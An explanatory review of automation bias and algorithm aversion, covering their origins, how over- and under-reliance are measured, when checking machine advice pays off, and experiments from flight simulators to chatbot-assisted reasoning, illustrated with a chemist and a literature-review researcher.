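# Automation bias and algorithm aversion, and how they affect scientists who use AI-generated results

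## What automation bias and algorithm aversion are

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors that people make when a machine gives them advice. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than human judgment that is equally good or worse. The first term comes from research on aircraft cockpits and the second from the psychology of forecasting.

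A chemist looking for a drug could make either error. A model predicts that a certain compound will bind to a protein, and the chemist can test the compound, trust the prediction and build on it, or drop the compound. Tests take time and money, so the chemist cannot check all of the model's predictions. Suppose the laboratory's notebooks record failures for three close relatives of this compound. If the chemist trusts the model without reading the notebooks, or reads them and dismisses the failures, and the compound then fails to bind, the chemist has made the kind of error that automation bias produces. Now suppose instead that the model has a better record than a senior chemist in the laboratory. A chemist who drops the model's compound, but would have tested it if the senior colleague had recommended it, is showing algorithm aversion. If dropping the compound was a mistake, the mistake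 goes unnoticed because nobody tests the compound afterwards.

### Where the two ideas come from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in work for NASA. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed to automate cockpits because human error caused many accidents, and Mosier and Skitka studied whether the new aids introduced new kinds of error. Skitka described two kinds in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on part of this work. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong machine advice even though other available information contradicts it. The chemist who builds on the false binding prediction makes a commission error. The same chemist would make an omission error by overlooking a toxic group in the molecule because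 the screening software raised no warning.

People can make commission errors either because they never look at the information that contradicts the machine or because they look at it and discount it. Skitka ran several studies to find out which happens, showing participants the machine's advice and the other evidence with equal prominence.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined a wider set of terms. "Use" is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation, and they blamed much of it on false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, and even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is very rare. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for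 how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse from the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse they point to paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

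The research behind algorithm aversion goes back further. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared a statistical formula with expert judgment on questions such as who would violate parole and how students would perform. The formula did as well as the experts or better every time. A later review found that clinicians did no better than the formula even when they had extra information, such as interviews. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gathered evidence that simple linear models, which only add up a few weighted scores, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting the success of graduate students. The exact weights mattered surprisingly little. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that the algorithms were 10% more accurate than the experts on average.

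People still preferred human forecasters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one cause of it, which is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. By "algorithm" they meant any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, so the term covers a points score worked out on paper as well as a neural network. Rejecting an algorithm counts as aversion only if the algorithm is at least as good as the alternative, so a chemist who rightly ignores a poor model is not showing aversion. Later researchers sometimes found the reverse preference, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

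### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Recent work on AI advice often uses the plainer terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Advice can be correct or incorrect, and a person can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

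| | The person follows the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct reliance: the chemist pursues a compound that binds | Under-reliance: the chemist drops a compound that binds |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance: the chemist pursues a compound that does not bind | Correct self-reliance: the chemist drops a compound that does not bind |

Commission errors fall in the lower left cell. Omission errors do too, if the absence of a warning counts as an output that the person follows. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) adds a middle row for advice that is about as good as the person's own answer would have been. Following or refusing such advice does little harm.

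The table sorts cases by outcome and does not show what caused them. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so encourage remedies, such as more training, that do not address some of the causes. A single case in the lower left cell does not establish a bias either. A chemist who follows a model with an excellent record will sometimes be wrong, and whether following it was a mistake depends on what the chemist could have known beforehand.

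### Trust, reliance and complacency

Lee and See distinguish between trusting a machine and relying on it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's output. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A chemist who doubts a model may still follow it because the order for compounds has to go out that afternoon.

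In a flight simulation described in Skitka's report, students underestimated the accuracy of a monitoring aid but still relied on it too much. The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, and the students afterwards put the figure at about 82% on average. Yet they followed an average of about four of its six false directives, although they knew that the gauges contradicting those directives were always accurate. A researcher who had only asked about trust would have concluded that they trusted the aid too little. Studies that rely on questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence about what people do.

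Automation complacency, a narrower idea than either, means checking a machine too little while monitoring it, usually because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey link it to handling several tasks at once. A chemist who glances at the log of an automated screening system while writing a grant application risks complacency. A chemist who reads a single prediction with full attention and accepts it against the evidence may show automation bias without being complacent.

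### How researchers measure the errors

The most direct way to detect automation bias is to make a machine err at chosen points and count how many people go along with it. Skitka's aid covered 100 events, but it failed to announce six of them and gave a false directive on another six. Participants knew that their other instruments were always accurate, so obeying a false directive was clearly a commission error. People also miss events when they work without a machine, so to measure omission errors, Skitka ran a second group with no aid and compared the two groups on the same events.

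A stricter version records each person's answer before they see the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a correct first answer. This rules out people who would have been wrong anyway. But it also requires everyone to form their own view first, which people who let a machine replace their own search may never do in ordinary work.

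Other studies measure how often people and the machine agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the agreement fraction, which is the share of cases where the person's answer matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often a person who first disagreed adopts the advice. Agreement is easy to record but can be misleading. If a chemist and a model each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 81 compounds and both wrong on about one. They will therefore agree on about 82% of the compounds even if the chemist never looks at the model's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, that agreement mixes cases where the person relied on the machine with cases where the two happened to coincide. Even where the machine did influence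 the person, a high rate of agreement may only mean that the machine was usually right.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with both problems by counting acceptance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and by counting correct and incorrect advice separately. Where a dataset has no first answers, the paper estimates them from a control group that saw no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, which is an acceptance rate of 75%.

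Numerical estimates call for a finer measure, because a person can move part of the way. The usual one is the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues credit to Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the chemist first gives the compound a 30% chance of binding, the model puts it at 80%, and the chemist settles on 45%. The chemist has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. If the chemist had moved away from the advice, down to 20%, the weight would be −0.2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the weight by assuming that people average the two estimates according to how informative they think each one is. A weight *w* would then imply that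 they consider the advice *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as informative as their own first estimate. For the chemist, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43 times.

The ratio can be extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a chemist who starts at 78%, sees advice of 80% and ends at 84% gets a weight of 3. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often clip values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

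A low weight on a model's advice is also not enough to show algorithm aversion, because people tend to underweight outside advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although 50% would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well-meant. So a chemist who gives a model a weight of 0.3 may be treating it just like a colleague. To show aversion, an experimenter has to find that people give more weight to advice of the same quality when it comes from a human.

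Dietvorst and colleagues tested algorithm aversion with a choice that affected participants' pay. Participants forecast how well students had done in a business degree, and each chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay for ten predictions, at a dollar for each one that came close enough. The model outperformed the humans in all of the studies, so choosing their own forecasts lowered participants' pay on average. The test is realistic in that aversion costs people money. However, the choice is all-or-nothing, and a person who picks their own forecasts may be overconfident without being averse to algorithms. To address this possibility, the researchers ran a further study in which participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

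### Why one person can show both errors

The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on a model. Over-reliance means following its wrong outputs and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones, so a person who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones will do both. Suppose a model is right about 80 compounds out of 100, and a chemist follows 70 of its predictions, chosen without regard to their quality. Following 70% of the predictions seems sensible when the model is 80% accurate, but on average the chemist will follow 14 of the 20 wrong predictions and reject 24 of the 80 right ones, making 38 errors in total.

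Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, resolution as how finely that trust follows differences in the machine's ability, and specificity as whether it attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. If a model predicts binding well and toxicity badly, a chemist who trusts it moderately on everything will rely too little on the binding predictions and too much on the toxicity predictions. Making the chemist more trusting or more sceptical overall reduces one error and increases the other. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* measures both how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. A chemist with poor resolution can score badly on both measures.

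All of these measures assume one piece of advice, one decision and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions holds for large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in fluent language. A scientist may go back and forth with an LLM for an hour, accept its framing of a problem, reject its conclusion and keep two of its five arguments, some of which are sound. No single moment in that exchange counts as following or rejecting the LLM's advice. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final draft, how early suggestions influence later decisions, and whether the user opens the sources to check them.

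## When following a machine's advice is a mistake

Researchers usually measure over-reliance and under-reliance by how each decision turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and proposes strategy-graded reliance instead, which depends on whether the person or the machine was more likely to be right at the time. The two standards often conflict, because following a machine that is sometimes wrong can be the best policy available.

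### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a researcher compiling a review must decide whether each of 100 papers meets the inclusion criteria. The researcher and a model each judge every paper from its abstract. Both are right about 65 papers and both are wrong about 5. Only the model is right about 20, and only the researcher is right about 10. They therefore disagree on 30 papers, and the researcher's policy on when to follow the model matters only for those.

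| Policy | Wrong model answers followed in the 30 disagreements | Right model answers rejected | Papers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Always follow the model | 10 | 0 | 85 |
| Follow it in 80% of disagreements, at random | 8 | 4 | 83 |
| Follow it only when it is right | 0 | 0 | 95 |

A researcher who cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones does best by always following it, even though this leads to ten over-reliance errors. The researcher who follows it 80% of the time makes twice as many over-reliance errors as under-reliance errors, but that ratio does not show that more scepticism would help. If the researcher followed the model in only half of the disagreements, without getting better at judging its answers, the score would fall from 83 to 80.

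### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but most of their errors came from accepting its wrong advice. To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's.

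They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree. The "rational baseline" is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall (85 in the example). The "rational benchmark" is the ideal decision-maker's score. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often.

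The framework then splits a person's shortfall into two parts. To do this, it calculates the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as this person does. The benchmark minus that score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong overall rate. That score minus the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark, but counting papers is simpler in the example.

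Suppose the abstracts contain enough information to tell every correct model answer from every incorrect one. The ideal decision-maker then scores 95 and follows the model in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A researcher with a reliance level of 80% follows it in 24. At best, those 24 would include all 20 papers on which the model is right and 4 on which it is wrong, for a score of 91. Following the model too often therefore lowers the score by 4, and following it in the wrong cases lowers it by another 8, to 83.

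Now suppose that nothing in the abstracts separates good answers from bad. The ideal decision-maker then does best by following the model every time, which scores 85. The same researcher now loses 2 papers by under-relying on the model, but has no discrimination loss. In an intermediate case, the model marks 12 of the disagreements as uncertain, and it is right on 4 of those 12 and on 16 of the other 18. The best policy is to overrule the model on the marked papers and follow it on the rest.

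| What the researcher can see | Best possible score | Best reliance level | Papers lost by following at the wrong rate | Papers lost by following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates good answers from bad | 85 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| A partly informative warning | 89 | 60% | 2 | 4 |
| Everything needed to separate them | 95 | 67% | 4 | 8 |

The researcher behaves identically in all three rows, so whether 80% is too much or too little depends on what information was available. Decision quality can also vary at the same rate. At 80%, the score could be anywhere from 79 to 91. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they could be right in anything from a third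 of cases to all of them.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, online participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have improved on the AI alone.

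The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain in such experiments because each question or review is unique, so researchers can only put bounds on what an ideal reader could have learned from it. Guo and colleagues mainly used the upper bound, which makes people look worse, although their conclusions also held with a more cautious estimate. The method also requires a record of what each person would have answered alone, and it covers only choices between two answers.

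### When checking is worth the cost

The researcher in the example could also check a paper by reading it in full. If a check always finds and fixes an error, it is worth doing when

chance of error × harm of error > cost of checking

Suppose a full reading takes 20 minutes and a wrong decision causes 100 minutes of extra work later. The model is wrong about 15% of the papers, so accepting one of its answers adds an average of 15 minutes of work, which is less than the 20 minutes needed to check it. Over all 100 papers, accepting every answer would add 1,500 minutes of work, while checking them all would take 2,000 minutes.

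Checking only the papers where the researcher and the model disagree saves time if the researcher can find those papers quickly. The model is wrong on 10 of the 30 papers where they disagree, an expected harm of 33 minutes per paper. It is wrong on 5 of the 70 where they agree, an expected harm of about 7 minutes per paper. Checking the 30 disagreements takes 600 minutes, and the five remaining errors add another 500, for a total of 1,100 minutes. But to find the disagreements, the researcher has to read all the abstracts, which at four minutes each adds 400 minutes and cancels the saving. If the abstracts took any longer to read, accepting all the model's answers unchecked would take the least time.

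Checks miss some errors, and a person who finds one may fail to correct it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both possibilities in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI. In the model, the expected gain from a check is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the net value of redoing the work. For example, an AI might have a one-in-three chance of making an error that does 100 minutes of harm, and a check might catch 60% of such errors. If the worker needs 25 minutes to redo the task and gets it right 75% of the time, redoing it prevents 75 minutes of harm on average. The expected gain from the check is then ⅓ × 0.6 × (75 − 25) = 10 minutes, so a check that takes longer than that is not worth doing.

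Huang and colleagues also distinguish the harm an error does to the worker from the harm it does to the institution. Suppose an assistant screens papers for the review and would do only 30 of the 100 minutes of extra work that an error causes. The assistant's expected harm from a disputed paper is 10 minutes, so a 20-minute check is not worthwhile for the assistant, although it would save the team 13 minutes on average. Huang and colleagues prove that even fully rational workers can lower the quality of an institution's work in this way. They also show that a slight difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

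Checking matters more when an AI carries out a task in several steps, because a mistake at one step can spoil the later ones. If each of five steps has an independent 70% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 17% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a person should stop such a system to check its work. In a simulated image-editing task, it was best to check nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less.

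### When apparent bias is reasonable

If checking takes effort and being right earns little, people may reasonably accept some wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. Making errors easier to spot also reduced it, and none of the 15 participants whose display highlighted where the AI's route went through a wall accepted a wrong answer. Explanations of the AI's route made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, where checking the route took much less effort than solving the maze.

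So over-reliance is not a fixed habit, at least in maze tasks. But these results do not show that people check the right amount, because someone who checks more when the pay rises may be checking too little at both rates.

A similar dispute concerns automation complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them constantly and may miss a failure even while dividing attention as well as possible. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* therefore models how an ideal operator would divide attention in a flight simulation and compares earlier data with that standard. People whose automation was consistently reliable monitored it inefficiently at first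 but improved over time, whereas complacency should grow as a machine builds up a good record.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a participant's decision biased only if the participant had enough information to work out the best response, at least in principle. That information includes how the experimenters score responses, how common each outcome is and how the AI's advice relates to the truth.

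In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book flights. They know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a flight predicted to be late has an 80% chance of being late. If only a tenth are late, the chance is 31%, and a passenger who minds booking a late flight as much as missing out on a punctual one should book anyway. An experimenter who doesn't tell participants how common delays are therefore cannot fairly call either following or ignoring the prediction a bias.

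Hullman and colleagues also ask experimenters to judge participants by the same rule used to pay them, and to compare their scores with the best attainable score instead of a perfect one. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 25 judged answers by a different rule from the one used for payment.

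Skitka's flight simulation shows more convincingly than most studies that following a machine's advice was a mistake. Participants knew the gauges were accurate, so the aid's good record could not justify obeying a directive that contradicted the gauges. But participants who did not look at the gauges may have reasonably judged that checking was not worth the effort. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure the effort of checking and show that people checked less often than was in their own interest.

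### How well people and AI perform together

Many experiments do not record enough to separate these causes, but they do show whether people with AI outperform people or AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. The paper expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

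Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The researcher who follows the model in a random 80% of disagreements shows the same pattern, scoring 83, compared with 75 alone and 85 for the model. Results varied widely. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations also scored 0.27 below the better of the two on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They scored 0.19 above it on tasks where people created something, such as a text, but that figure rests on only 34 results and is not clearly different from zero.

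Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying bird images scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit that explanation. People could have reached 69% on hotel reviews by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements, but random following could not have produced the 90% on birds, because that is higher than either the people or the AI scored alone.

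Experimental design may explain part of the average loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 reported studies in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, participants had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. Human–AI combinations fell short of the better performer by 0.17 without feedback and beat it by 0.12 with feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could account for the pattern.

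With newer AI, people and AI together still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone as well, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

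## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

The first laboratory experiments on automation bias, in the 1990s, used flight simulators. Recent ones use chatbots or simulated AI advice, and most of their participants are students or people recruited online.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engines for faults. They had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people noticed failures very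 efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the best-known scenario, the alerting system reported an engine fire although the other engine instruments showed normal readings. All the pilots who received this false warning shut the engine down. When they explained their decisions afterwards, pilots were likely to remember supporting signs that had never appeared.

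A pilot with a second engine may reasonably prefer a needless shutdown to a possible fire, so shutting down the engine does not clearly prove bias. The false memories are harder to justify. A pilot who remembers several signs of fire will not realise that the warning alone prompted the decision, and neither will an investigator who relies on the pilot's account.

The pilot study also did not measure how many problems people would miss without any automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, with 80 students in the flight simulation described earlier. Half had the monitoring aid and half had only their instruments. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Of the students with the aid, 23% obeyed all six of its false directives, and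 only one student obeyed none.

Over all 100 events, Skitka reported an average of 88.7 correct responses with the aid and 83.7 without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 on which it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have done better without it only if it failed on more than about a fifth of all events. According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that result as a warning about modern cockpit design. The experiment shows that the aid caused new errors, but not that the students should have worked without it.

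### Why people go along with the machine

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for automation bias: people move their attention to other tasks, avoid effort, defer to a source that seems superior, or feel that the machine shares their responsibility. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention the central role and treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. A person who looks less often at the original instruments will make omission errors, and may also make commission errors by failing to notice that the instruments contradict the machine's advice. As long as nothing visibly goes wrong, the person has no reason to start checking again. The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices.

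The monitoring experiment supports this account, since the failures went unnoticed only when other tasks competed for attention. Skitka's results fit it less well. If the aid had freed attention for other work, students with the aid should have been better at the steering task, which needed the most constant attention. Their steering was not significantly better, and both groups rated the session as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. Attention also cannot explain every commission error, because people sometimes look at the contradicting evidence and fail to take it in.

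#### Avoiding effort

People may follow a machine because disagreeing with it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online participants, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had produced these figures themselves, imitating the kinds of error that language models make. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value for any they marked incorrect.

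The extra effort of typing made people mark fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra typing (68%) than without it (66%), but this difference disappeared after adjustment for differences between participants.

Many of the accepted errors had little to do with effort. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), which suggests that the wrong ones seldom looked suspicious. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell how many of these errors people would have made alone.

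The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that compared hiring choices made with and without AI advice. Without advice, participants' choices between job candidates showed little bias. When they saw recommendations from a severely biased simulated AI, their choices matched its picks around 90% of the time. The advice clearly changed their choices, but the experiment does not show whether they followed it to save effort or because they believed it.

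#### Deferring to a superior source

If people follow machines because they trust them over their own judgment, those with the most positive views of AI should make the most errors. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a test of this in which 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from either human experts or an algorithm trained for the task, and the guidance was right exactly half the time. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only when they were told the guidance came from AI.

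The human label separates deference to AI from deference to advice in general. Still, the finding concerns differences between people and does not show that participants followed the AI more than the human experts overall. The labels also gave participants a reason to defer, since one described the guidance as the prediction of 100 humans with expertise in facial recognition.

Beck and colleagues found a similar pattern for attitudes. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate, although they rejected more correct figures. The researchers had measured attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced them, but they had these measurements for fewer than half of the participants. In both studies, people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

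#### Sharing responsibility

People often work less hard in a group because they expect others to do part of the job, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. The evidence for this explanation is the weakest. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, regardless of what they had been told. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Holding students accountable for accuracy did reduce their errors in a later experiment by the same research group.

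Skitka's group also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Each crew member may have left the checking to the other or to the machine. But two people who trust the same machine for the same reasons would also make the same errors, even if both felt fully responsible. A second person who sees the same output is therefore not an independent check on it.

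Skitka also considered that people may prefer doing something to doing nothing. Such a preference could explain why they obey a false directive to act, but not why they miss events that the aid fails to report. It also does not fit the emissions task, where going along with the AI took less action than correcting it.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

A cockpit aid signals an event or recommends an action, whereas a chatbot can give a complete answer with a fluent explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often adopt such answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments using reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents,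 but the correct answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each worked on seven problems. About two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

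That 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and people without the chatbot were wrong on more than half of the problems. The fall of about 14 percentage points in accuracy is the better measure of the harm, and it is still large. Correct answers raised accuracy by about 25 points, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time would slightly raise average accuracy, to about 51%. At these rates, it would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the problems before access to it lowered average accuracy.

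Shaw and Nave did not directly observe how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. Some people may have thought hard about a wrong explanation and found it convincing, which would produce the same scores as accepting it without thought. The confidence measures are better evidence that people failed to notice the errors. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77% in the first experiment. In the third, which measured confidence on each problem, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

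The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. If people follow AI mainly to save effort, a deadline should make them follow it more. Participants with the deadline scored worse, but they consulted the chatbot on 50% of problems, compared with 54% for those without one, and followed its wrong answers about as often. This is only modest evidence against the effort explanation, because the deadline may have left too little time to ask the chatbot.

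In the third experiment, people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 58% of its wrong answers, down from 80%, and 92% of its right answers, up from 88%. So they became better at choosing when to follow the chatbot, not just more sceptical. Because every rewarded participant also received feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback.

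#### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Wrong advice can also make people answer a question they would otherwise have declined. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let participants decline any of them. They chose details rarely described in text, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented a wrong answer.

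In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the rates were 35% without it and 1% with it. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

The AI also reduced the number of correct answers. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people who were not paid for correct answers got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Since the AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 without the AI to 76 with it, on a scale of 100. Only a little of this rise can come from fewer people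 saying "I don't know". Even if everyone who said this without the AI had reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining answers would have been about 36.

Without a penalty for errors, participants lose nothing by guessing, so a low rate of "I don't know" is not necessarily a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer left their pay unchanged. Under this rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, participants received a reminder of the rule at every question.

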